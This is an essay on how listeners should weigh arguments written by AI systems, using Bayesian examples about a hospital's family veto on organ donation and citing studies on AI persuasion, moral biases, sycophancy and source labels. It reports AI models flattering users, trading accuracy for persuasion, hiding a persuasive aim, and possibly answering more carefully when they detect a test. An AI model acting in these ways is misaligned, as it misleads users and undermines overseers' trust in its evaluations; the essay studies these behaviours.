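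A listener who ignores the origin and treats every argument as if a person had thought of it will be 75% confident in each one. That is 24 points too high for the campaigner's text and 5 points too low for the student's.

The table adds two cases. In one, someone asks the neutral question up to five times in separate chats and publishes the first answer that favours abolition. In the other, the listener knows only that an AI wrote the argument, and thinks it equally likely that the AI was told to argue this side or was asked a neutral question.

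| How the argument came about | Probability if the conclusion is true | Probability if it is false | Listener's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A human author thought of it | 0.60 | 0.20 | 75% |
| An AI had orders to argue this side | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| An AI answered a neutral question | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| An AI answered up to five times, and somebody published the first favourable answer | 1.00 | 0.67 | 60% |
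| An AI wrote it, and the listener knows nothing else | 0.88 | 0.55 | 61% |

The case of repeated asking assumes that answers vary independently from chat to chat. If the system gave the same answer every time, the figure would stay at 80% no matter how often someone asked.

A listener should move from 61% to 51% on learning that the system was told what to argue, or to 80% on learning that it was asked a neutral question. Once they know this, the fact that an AI wrote the argument is no further evidence about whether it is sound. The AI label can also suggest the wrong figure. If the bioethicist worked out the argument and had a chatbot tidy the prose, the figures for a human author still apply. If a human debater's side was chosen by a coin toss, the figure for the campaigner's chatbot applies.

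These figures apply to someone who has not yet examined the argument. A listener who reads the campaigner's text and finds the comparison with a will sound can reasonably be well over 51% confident in abolition. A weak text should count against abolition, just as a lobbyist's unconvincing case counts against the lobbyist's position, and on these figures it lowers confidence from 50% to 33%.

### Model, instructions, deployer and selection

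To find out how the text came about, a listener has to ask which model produced it, what instructions the model received, who deployed the model, and how somebody selected the output.

The instructions an AI is given can matter more than which model it is. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave one copy of GPT-4o deontological principles, which put moral rules first, and another utilitarian principles, which put overall well-being first. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the copies a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after the discussion. In that final round, those who had talked to the deontological copy still showed a shift towards rules, and those who had talked to the utilitarian copy a shift towards consequences. Someone who knew only that the arguments came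 from GPT-4o could not have predicted which approach they would favour.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act as more than moderately wrong, and for strictness if they had rated it as less than moderately wrong. On a nine-point scale, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when it argued for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer a second time, which would produce the same pattern, but the researchers report checks that rule out this explanation. The 53 participants found this chatbot no more or less convincing than one that made no moral case.

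The deployer is whoever builds the product or runs the campaign, and often adds instructions that users never see. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same questions to four models through developer interfaces and through consumer apps. In one test, each model read 1,000 disputes twice, once from each side, and judged whether the person telling the story was at fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found neither side at fault in 82% of disputes through the developer interface but in only 43% through the app. More often, however, the apps flattered users more than the developer interfaces did. A listener who looks up a model's record should therefore check whether the testers used the app or the developer interface.

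Selection can also be automatic. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, trained a model to predict which reply would most change a person's mind. At each turn of a conversation, their system generated at least 12 replies and sent only the one predicted to be most persuasive. With open-source models, this made conversations 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A person reading the reply could not tell that the system had discarded at least 11 others.

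### Persuasion and accuracy

The same trade-off appeared throughout that study, which *Science* published in 2025. Nearly 77,000 UK adults took part, and most of them talked to one of 19 models instructed to change their minds on a political issue. The researchers rated the accuracy of about 466,000 claims the models made, mostly using an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals.

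Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The instruction to supply facts and evidence persuaded people most but lowered accuracy. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

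People seem to have been persuaded by the number of claims rather than by the falsehoods among them. Telling one model to use made-up information increased its inaccurate claims without making it more persuasive. A model that has to supply many claims probably gets more of them wrong.

For the donation argument, this mainly affects the factual premises. If Premise 2 rests on three factual claims, each 70% likely to be accurate, and errors are independent, there is a 34% chance that all three are accurate, compared with 59% at the average error rate. The models in the study are well behind today's, and newer ones may do better. But among the models studied, accuracy did not improve steadily with newer models. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, a higher share than for the much older GPT-3.5.

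### Inaction and the wording of the question

A model asked a neutral question, rather than told to persuade, may still lean towards one kind of answer. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that in the first of the paper's four studies, 285 Americans and the models responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

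They also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in everyday dilemmas modelled on Reddit posts, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between a question and its reverse, while the gap for the models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether hospitals should stop letting families veto donation and when asked whether hospitals should let them.

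The biases may come from how companies train a language model to be a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues' last study compared versions of Llama 3.1, and the chatbot version showed both biases strongly, while the version without chatbot training did not.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the preference for inaction on a larger scale, with 218 pairs of scenarios and eight models. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. One version asks whether to have the friend do it, and the other asks whether to stop the friend, who is about to do it. Answering "no" to both means leaving the deer alive in one version and letting the friend kill it in the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "no" to both questions in 6% of pairs and Gemma 3 12B in 55%. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. These rates are higher than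 usual because the researchers chose scenarios that were likely to bring out the bias. The eight models averaged 30% on the chosen scenarios and 17% on a random sample of all the valid ones.

The consistency test for human moral judges also works on these pairs, if one outcome in each pair is really better. Gemma 3 12B contradicted itself on 56% of the pairs, so it was right at most 72% of the time on those scenarios. For Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the eight models, the upper limit is 92%. Nobody knows how far below these limits the models' actual accuracy was.

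Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found similar problems in newer models. Across 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, every configuration showed at least one bias that came from the form of the answer, such as a tendency to choose a particular word or the option printed first. Reversing the question did not always expose the bias. GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly neutral on that check, but it had a strong bias towards the affirmative verdict whatever labels Huang used for the options.

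The models' underlying positions were steadier than their yes-or-no answers. When they stated a decision in their own words and another model recorded it, the results closely matched their ratings on numerical scales. A written answer is therefore a better guide to a model's position than a one-word verdict, though a steady position can still be wrong.

A listener who knows about a bias can allow for it. Suppose a model recommends abolishing the veto 70% of the time when abolition is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Like the student's system, it is right 80% of the time on average. A recommendation to abolish has a likelihood ratio of 7, so it should make a listener who started at 50% about 88% confident in abolition. A recommendation to keep the veto should make the same listener only 75% confident in keeping it. The recommendation that goes against the model's bias is stronger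 evidence, for the same reason that a lobbyist's damaging concession is.

### Flattery in personal disputes

Users can also bias an answer by revealing which side they are on. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the community had judged that the poster was in the wrong. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, affirmed what the poster had done in 51% of these cases on average.

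Suppose the forum's verdicts are right and the models would also affirm 95% of people who had done nothing wrong. Someone who starts out 50% confident of being in the right should then be only 65% confident after a model approves. Criticism would be much stronger evidence, and should leave them 91% confident of being in the wrong.

More recent models still flatter users. Klem and Peters found flattery in ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as well as in DeepSeek. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model gave users more considerations for their own side than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. So if a person tells a chatbot that they oppose the family veto and asks whether they are right, the answer is likely to be closer to the campaigner's text than to the student's, even though nobody asked for persuasion.

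High ratings from readers don't make up for any of this. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of the philosopher who writes *The New York Times*'s ethics column, and people rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Maier, one of Cheung's co-authors, pointed out to Dolan that such ratings don't mean the advice is sounder. The raters had no correct answers to check against, so they could judge only how the advice read, and a model can write well on either side of a question. Readers also can't always tell from the text whether an AI wrote it. Participants in *A moral Turing test* often struggled to distinguish AI justifications from human ones.

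### Many copies and good test scores

If one neutral answer raises a listener's confidence to 80%, ten matching answers from the same model should raise it less than ten independent advisers would. If those advisers were each right 80% of the time and all agreed, the odds that they were right would be 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Ten chats with one model all run on the same trained network, so a mistake it picked up in training will probably appear in most of them.

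Suppose that each of the ten copies is right 80% of the time, and that they share a single answer on half of all questions and answer independently on the other half. If all ten favour abolition, the listener should be 82% confident, barely more than the 80% that one answer would justify. The increase is small because unanimity is mostly a sign that the copies shared an answer. Copies that share an answer are always unanimous, whereas independent advisers this accurate would be unanimous only about one time in nine.

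Asking the model the same question several times can still show whether an answer was a fluke. If six chats out of ten favour abolition, the model has no firm position.

Agreement among models from different companies is better evidence than agreement among copies of one model, but models from different companies still aren't fully independent. Huang found that models from three companies broadly agreed on how to rank the dilemmas. They may agree because they are right, or because they learned from much of the same human writing.

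A large number of arguments is also less impressive when they all come from the same source. A campaigner with a chatbot can now produce twenty in an afternoon, in different styles and under different names, and together they are worth little more than one.

Test scores are evidence of how reliable a model is in ordinary use only if it behaves there as it does in tests. A model might detect signs that a conversation is a test, such as an unusually tidy dilemma, and answer more carefully. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a model is right 90% of the time everywhere, or right 90% of the time in tests and 60% of the time elsewhere. Even a thousand test questions could not show which is true, because the test scores would be the same in both cases. The listener should therefore expect the model to be right 75% of the time in ordinary use. Checking a sample of answers from ordinary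 use would help, as would writing tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

### AI as an epistemic authority

Even when a model has a good record in ordinary use, a listener still has to decide how to combine its verdict with their own judgement. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that users should replace their own reasons with a system's verdict when the system is reliably better than they are. Lange calls this AI preemptionism. The argument for it is that mixing in a worse judgement can only reduce accuracy.

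Lange rejects the view, partly because users may wrongly assume that the system has already accounted for everything they know. He also objects that when a system gives a verdict without reasons, users who drop their own reasons are left with none. On his alternative, a total-evidence account, the system's output is a weighty reason that users add to their own.

A simple calculation supports Lange. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a user 70% of the time, and that they make mistakes independently. When they disagree, the user should side with the system, just as a preemptionist would. But the user should be only 79% confident, compared with 95% when the two agree. A preemptionist would be 90% confident in both cases, which is too confident when they disagree.

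Lange's own rule is less gradual than this. Users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

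Lange thinks few current systems qualify for this kind of deference, though some narrow tools for reading medical images come close. A general chatbot that argues about the family veto does not, because the calibration problem makes it hard to validate anyone on moral questions, researchers have documented several biases, and capable philosophers disagree about the answer. The chatbot's verdict is still evidence, but a listener has no grounds for deferring to it.

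Other philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. Boisseau (2026) argues against the popular analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something can be both an expert and a scientific instrument. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, starts from the problem that most definitions of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, while current AI systems probably have no intentions. Bell proposes reasoning about these systems *as if* they were human testifiers where the similarities are relevant, without claiming that they are.

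The classification matters little to a listener deciding how much to believe. A thermometer's reading is evidence that a room is warm even though the thermometer has no intentions. The classification matters more on Moran's view that a speaker who tells people something takes responsibility for its truth. A bioethicist who misreports interviews can lose their career, but a chatbot has none, so the listener should ask whether its deployer would face any consequences for its mistakes.

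### An AI that argues for its own moral status

The difficulties are greatest when an AI system argues that it has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake. Suppose a chatbot says, "Any being that can suffer deserves moral consideration. I can suffer. Therefore, I deserve moral consideration." The argument is valid, and the listener can assess the general principle in the usual way. But "I can suffer" is about the speaker, so it is true when a person says it and may be false when a chatbot does.

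A person's statement that they are suffering is usually good evidence that they are, because people seldom say so when nothing is wrong. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing about suffering and could produce the same sentence whether or not it feels anything. Its developer may also have trained it to deny having feelings, or to talk about them freely. If the training would have led to the same words whether or not the model has feelings, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the model's claim or denial is not evidence either way.

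If a model's statements about its feelings don't depend on whether it has any, a claim to have feelings is uninformative, even from a model that its developer trained to deny them. Such a claim resembles the lobbyist's damaging concession, but the lobbyist knew something about the subject.

When an AI argues that AI systems deserve moral consideration, the listener can't easily check whether it is self-interested. It has a stake in the conclusion only if it can suffer, so the listener would first have to settle whether it can. The developer's interests are easier to identify, but they conflict. Customers may prefer a companion that seems to have feelings, while the company may not want obligations towards its product.

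A listener who discounts the system's word should return to whatever they believed before, not conclude that the system cannot suffer. Bell presumes that current AI systems have no mental states, but accepts that this is uncertain and that some philosophers are more optimistic. Better evidence would have to come from how a system works, or from a model that had never seen human descriptions of feelings and so could not be imitating them. The arguments are also worth considering, since a good point about what suffering requires is just as good when a chatbot makes it.

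### When ignoring the origin is irrational

It is irrational to ignore the fact that an AI produced an argument when four conditions hold together:

1. The listener has left some premise unchecked.
2. The argument's origin changes how probable that premise is.
3. The listener has no better information about the process that would make the label redundant.
4. The difference could alter the listener's decision.

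Suppose that a member of a hospital's ethics committee starts out 50% confident that abolishing the family veto is right, and will vote for abolition only if that rises above 70%. The member has not checked the argument's claims about families' distress. On the illustrative figures, a member who assumes that a person thought of the argument will be 75% confident and vote for abolition. A member who takes into account that an AI wrote it, and knows nothing else about the process, will be 61% confident and vote against. A member who knows that an AI wrote it but votes as if they didn't know is ignoring evidence that should have changed their vote, which isn't true of a member who was never told.

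If any of the conditions fails, ignoring the label does no harm to the decision. The committee might have checked all four premises thoroughly, including by searching for opposing considerations itself. The AI might only have tidied the prose of a case the bioethicist had worked out, which would leave Premise 2 as probable as before. The campaigner might have published the instructions and every output, in which case the committee should use those and can ignore the label. Or the member might need only 55% confidence to vote for abolition, and would then vote the same way at 61% as at 75%.

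The second condition can be met by a rise or a fall in probability. Suppose the committee knows that the system wrote the argument in response to the student's neutral question, and that it is right about such questions 80% of the time. A member who dismisses the text because an AI wrote it will leave the probability at 50% when it should be 80%, and will vote to keep a veto they had good reason to abolish.

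## When a listener should set the source aside

Whether a listener should use information about a source depends partly on how well they can use it. A committee member who overreacts to an AI label may make a worse mistake than one who ignores a label that should have changed their vote.

### Free information and ideal listeners

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free information before deciding. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why people should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Janina Hosiasson had given a closely related argument in 1931.

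The committee member who will vote for abolition only above 70% confidence illustrates the theorem. Suppose a vote for abolition gains 3 points if it is right and loses 7 if it is wrong, while keeping the veto scores 0 either way. If the member knows only that an AI wrote the argument, they are 61% confident. A vote for abolition would then average 0.61 × 3 − 0.39 × 7 = −0.9 points, so the member keeps the veto.

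Now suppose the member can find out, without losing any points, whether somebody told the system what to argue or asked it a neutral question. The figures behind that 61% imply a 35% chance that the question was neutral. In that case the member would be 80% confident, and a vote for abolition would be worth 1 point. Otherwise confidence drops to 51% and the member votes to keep the veto. Finding out is therefore worth 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 points on average, compared with 0 for voting without asking.

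Good's proof generalizes this. A vote that stays the same whatever the member learns has the same average value whether or not the member asks. Voting for abolition regardless is worth −0.9 points in both cases. But a member who asks can choose the best vote for each answer, so

average value of the best vote for each answer ≥ value of the best single vote.

Under Good's theorem, a free observation has no expected benefit when the same vote is best whatever the observation reveals. Good thought the theorem also covered evidence people already have, because consulting one's own records is another free observation. An ideal listener who knows who gave an argument therefore has no reason to leave out the speaker's identity.

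Ahmed and Salow set out the theorem's assumptions in *Don't Look Now*. Getting the information must take no money, time or other resources, and looking at it must not change any fact the decision depends on. The decision-maker must also update by Bayes' rule and know in advance that they will.

Ahmed and Salow argue that looking at evidence can sometimes leave even unprejudiced people worse off. In their example, an unmarked clock has one hand and 60 positions, and you can read it only to within one position. If the hand points at 53, you can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so you become 67% confident that the number is even, and you pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. You lose because 53 is odd. You would also lose if the number were even, because you would then bet on odd. The example depends on the disputed view that you can have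 perceptual evidence without knowing exactly what it is. Prejudice is a more ordinary reason why looking at evidence can leave someone worse off.

### A listener who overreacts

Suppose a listener judges from an argument's content that the odds are 3 to 1 (75%) that its conclusion is right, then learns that an AI wrote it. In this illustrative example, the listener should divide the odds by 1.5, which would lower their confidence to 67%. But this listener distrusts anything a machine writes and divides the odds by 10. The table shows the average squared gap from the truth for each response, so lower is better.

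| What the listener does | Odds | Confidence | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divides by 1.5, as the label warrants | 2 | 67% | 0.222 |
| Ignores the label | 3 | 75% | 0.229 |
| Divides by 10 | 0.3 | 23% | 0.412 |

Ignoring the label barely worsens a listener's score here, while overreacting gives a worse score than the 0.25 somebody would get by always saying 50%. A mild overreaction doesn't do this harm. A listener who divided the odds by 2 would end at 60%, which is closer to the right answer than the 75% they would reach by ignoring the label. Ignoring the label is better only for listeners who would divide the odds by more than about 2.1.

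Underreacting to evidence is safer than overreacting. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, reports earlier proofs that people whose confidence moves only part of the way it should can never, on average, do worse with some information than with none. For people who overreact, the expected loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the decision. In one of Whitmeyer's examples, an action gains 20 or loses 30, so it is worth taking only above 60% confidence. The evidence justifies 56%, but an overreacting person goes up to 62.5%, takes the action and loses about 1.9 on average. So a listener who is unsure how much a label should count has a reason to adjust a little rather than a lot. However, people who underreact can fail to benefit from more detailed evidence, or even do worse with it.

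People seldom know the size of their own prejudices, and many don't know that they have them, so a listener who divides by 10 when they should divide by 1.5 usually can't correct the number. Following a rule of ignoring the label is easier, and it is easier still if somebody else removes the label.

### Where listeners make too much of the source

Readers should hardly need to know who wrote a comment to spot a fallacy in it, because the faulty reasoning is in front of them. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logical accuracy of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. In one of the fallacious comments, the writer argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Some participants read that a human had written the comments, others read that an AI had, and others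 saw no label. People had written all of the comments with AI help.

On a five-point scale, fallacious comments averaged 3.35 under the human label, 2.53 under the AI label and 2.40 with no label. A 0.8-point difference between identical texts is far too large. It arose because the human label made readers more lenient than they were with no label, not because the AI label made them harsher. Readers who saw the human label, or one that credited a human with AI help, also finished about three minutes sooner on average. Ratings of the sound comments were similar under every label. If this pattern holds elsewhere, removing a "human" label from a bad argument would do more good than removing an "AI" label.

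Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no significant difference between any two labels. But some other facts about a source strongly affect language models' judgments. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements under ten descriptions of the author. With no author named, average agreement stayed above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it in all four models. The drop was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at about 6 points overall and 24 points for statements about international politics.

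DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China." Its stated reason was that a Chinese person is expected to support the One-China Principle. The speaker's nationality should instead have counted in the statement's favour, because someone from China who defends Taiwanese independence may be taking a risk, much like a lobbyist who makes a damaging concession. Nationality seems to matter less when people judge a model's arguments. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) found in *The persuasive power of large language models* that models' persuasiveness did not depend on where people thought the models came from.

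Loi collected 2,976 ratings from newer and older models, using six short policy arguments attributed to different names. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average strength of 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an American anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the averages were 0.74 for CODEPINK and 0.72 for the College Republicans. A general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered both of its scores, so the model seems to have responded to how well the argument fitted the group. Loi did not test the arguments without a name, so the figures don't show whether one name lowered the rating or the other raised it. Some models, including GPT-4o, showed only small effects of this kind.

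In an earlier set of conversations, Loi found that the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, treated similar surprises in opposite ways. It raised its rating of an argument for relaxing Germany's limit on public debt from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, who is known for strictness about spending, on the grounds that his change of position made it more credible. But it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the argument was attributed to Saskia Esken, on the grounds that it did not fit her party's usual position. Both politicians were supposedly arguing against the position expected of them. A judge could reasonably count that in favour of both arguments, or leave it out of a score for argument strength, but should not count it for one and against the other without a reason.

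### Where listeners make too little of it

People who ask a chatbot for moral advice can make the opposite mistake. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, using everyday dilemmas such as whether to sell a laptop online for $300 after promising it to an uncle for $200. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but in the first experiment some of the 189 participants thought a philosopher had written it. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable, yet the advice influenced them equally whoever they thought had written it.

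In the second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot about other problems. It gave some of them sensible answers and others nonsense. When one participant complained about lazy teammates, it suggested doing daily interpretive dance and buying three kinds of potted plant. People rated the nonsensical version much lower, but its later advice about the laptop or a used car changed their judgements about as much as the sensible version's advice did.

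The third experiment, with 663 people, counts against the content-only reading of that result, in which participants judged the advice itself and forgot the adviser. A bare recommendation to sell the laptop online, followed by a restatement of the dilemma, moved people about 7 points towards selling on a 100-point scale. Good reasons moved them no further. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel unappreciated, moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow the recommendation as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong.

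If so, the participants were relying on a source while ignoring good evidence about how reliable it was. But the comparison between good reasons and no reasons may be weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the main reason for selling online is the extra $100, and the restated dilemma mentioned both prices. Less familiar reasons might have made a difference.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and was told to hide its aim of persuading them. Average support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot had no label, and by 13.1 points when a prominent label identified it as AI. But 98–99% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. They were right not to react to it, and the result isn't evidence that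 they neglected the source. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. That rule can affect people's views only where they would otherwise be unsure whether they were talking to one.

When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. People were right to be less persuaded, because a chatbot told to argue for one side would have made a good case whether or not that side was right. It is harder to say whether their support fell by the right amount. The facts and arguments they heard might have deserved some weight from any speaker, but they had also learned that the chatbot was hiding its purpose, which is a reason to doubt its facts. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that discovery from the effect of learning which side the chatbot had to take.

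Warnings about flattery have had less effect. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A plain AI label had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but did not reliably make them less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship. The study can't rule out a small effect on how right people felt. But approval from a system that always approves is no evidence that someone was right, and people who had read the warning should have given the chatbot's approval much less weight.

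### Prejudice, base rates and fairness

Overreacting to a source can also wrong the speaker. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it *testimonial injustice* when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Her best-known example is the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where white jurors refuse to believe Tom Robinson because he is Black, although the evidence shows that he is telling the truth. Accuracy and fairness both required the jurors to give his race no weight in judging whether he was telling the truth.

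It is harder to know what fairness requires when a group really does differ on average. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, discussed the conflict between fairness and base rates, the frequencies of a trait in different groups. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* quotes her as saying that, as long as crime rates differ between racial groups, a perfectly rational decision-maker will behave differently towards members of those groups. Living in such a society therefore "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable". Gendler calls this the sad conclusion, and the later paper disputes it. Puddifoot (2019) describes a similar conflict, in which treating everyone alike leads people to make judgements that don't reflect how traits are distributed.

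The conflict often disappears when the listener can get better information. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, gives the example of a factory that needs somebody strong to work a wood chipper. Men are stronger on average, so a recruiter who knows only each applicant's sex would favour men and sometimes reject a stronger woman. If the recruiter tests the applicants' strength, knowing their sex no longer helps predict who can do the job. This assumes that the test is accurate and that sex affects performance only through strength. Similarly, a listener who suspects that relatives often misremember hospital procedures can ask this relative for the hospital's letters.

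Schurz accepts that some conflict between good appointments and fairness remains when nobody can measure how qualified each candidate is. Using the group average will then usually produce better appointments, but will treat some individuals unfairly. Schurz points out that choosing at random, though it looks fairer, will usually pass over more qualified people for less qualified ones more often than using the average would.

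Good's theorem doesn't settle how to make that trade, because it covers only information that has no drawbacks in the decision-maker's view. If using a group average wrongs somebody, the listener should weigh that wrong against the gain in accuracy. A listener can accept that the average is evidence and still have good reason not to act on it.

Rima Basu thinks this may not be enough. In *The Specter of Normative Conflict* she asks whether fairness requires inaccuracy, and she has argued elsewhere that people can wrong others by what they believe about them, even if they never act on it. A guest at a black-tie dinner once asked Barack Obama, who was wearing a tuxedo, to fetch coffee. On Basu's view, the guest wronged him by assuming he was a waiter, even before asking.

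*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* denies that a belief can wrong anyone, but allows that the way someone arrives at it can. The guest may have owed Obama an open mind, for example, and your partner may owe you a chance to explain before deciding that you did something wrong. Whether or not a belief can wrong someone, a person who offers an argument about their own life has a claim to be heard before the listener decides how far to trust them.

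### Who is wronged when the speaker is an AI

It is less clear who could suffer an injustice when a listener discounts an argument because an AI wrote it. The AI could be wronged only if it has moral status, and a listener has little evidence about that. Even if it does, discounting its arguments only as much as its reliability warrants would not be prejudice. Listeners would come closer to the injustice Fricker describes if an AI had interests and they refused to consider anything it wrote about its own treatment.

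A listener can wrong a person by attaching an AI label to their ideas. The bioethicist whose chatbot only tidied the prose still did the work on the interviews, and a listener who dismisses the text also dismisses that work. The wording of the label can make a large difference. Nahar and colleagues had two further groups read the same comments, labeled either "human with AI assistance" or "AI with human assistance." Fallacious comments averaged 3.37 under the first label and 2.59 under the second. Participants took the first to mean that an AI had polished a human's ideas, and the second to mean that a human had refined an AI's. Those comments deserved the lower rating, but a writer with a good argument could lose credibility by choosing carelessly between the two labels.

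People who hold the same view as the AI can be wronged if listeners discount them too. Suppose a donor's widow believes, from her own experience, that families should not have a veto, and a campaigner's chatbot then argues for the same conclusion. Discounting the chatbot's text does the widow no injustice, as long as the listener does not also discount what she says. But listeners may come to associate the view with machine-written campaigns and stop listening to people who reached it by themselves.

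The argument also affects people who have taken no part in it. A committee that rejects abolition because of an AI label harms patients on the waiting list if abolition is right, and one that accepts a fluent case for it harms grieving families if abolition is wrong. Both groups can demand that the committee use the label as accurately as it can, which may mean trusting the text more or less, but neither can demand that it believe the AI.

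### Evidence that a court keeps from a jury

Courts have long dealt with evidence that is useful in principle but that people use badly. Under Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, which is close to the Bayesian definition. But Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if risks such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value. Rule 404 generally forbids using a person's character to show that they acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. A prosecutor usually can't argue that a defendant probably stole the car because he has stolen before, even though past thieves may well be more likely than others to steal.

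The rules for witnesses are different. A lawyer may, within limits, attack a witness's character for truthfulness, because jurors have to decide whether to take the witness's word. The law therefore admits facts about a speaker in roughly the same situation in which Battaly allows attacks on a speaker's character, when the listener is relying on the speaker's word.

Rule 403 suggests a way for the hospital's committee to decide whether to hide an argument's origin. In the biased-listener example, seeing the label improves a careful member's score by 0.007 and worsens an overreacting member's by 0.183. With those figures, hiding the label improves the average score if more than about one member in 27 would overreact that badly.

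The calculation favors showing the label when the source matters a great deal. Suppose the label should divide the odds by 6, as it might if a lobbyist were the only witness to the interviews. The right answer would then be 33%. The member who divides by 10 would be only 10 points too low, while one who never sees the label would be 42 points too high. So the committee has good reason to hide facts that should matter little but that people react to strongly, such as an author's race or a chatbot's grammar corrections, but no good reason to hide who collected the only data.

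Hiding a fact is also more dependable than revealing it and then telling people to ignore it. Bhatai and Oaksford doubt that jurors can disregard a witness's bad character when a judge directs them to. Their experiment tested everyday arguments, so extending it to jurors is an extrapolation, but it is plausible because people don't forget something when they are told to ignore it.

### Content first, source afterwards

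A listener who wants to use the source without overreacting to it can judge the argument before learning who made it. The committee's secretary could remove the names and ask each member to record how confident they are in each premise and which parts they could not check. Members could also write down how much they would adjust their confidence in those parts if the argument came from a bioethicist, a lobbyist or an AI system. The secretary would reveal the source only after they had done this.

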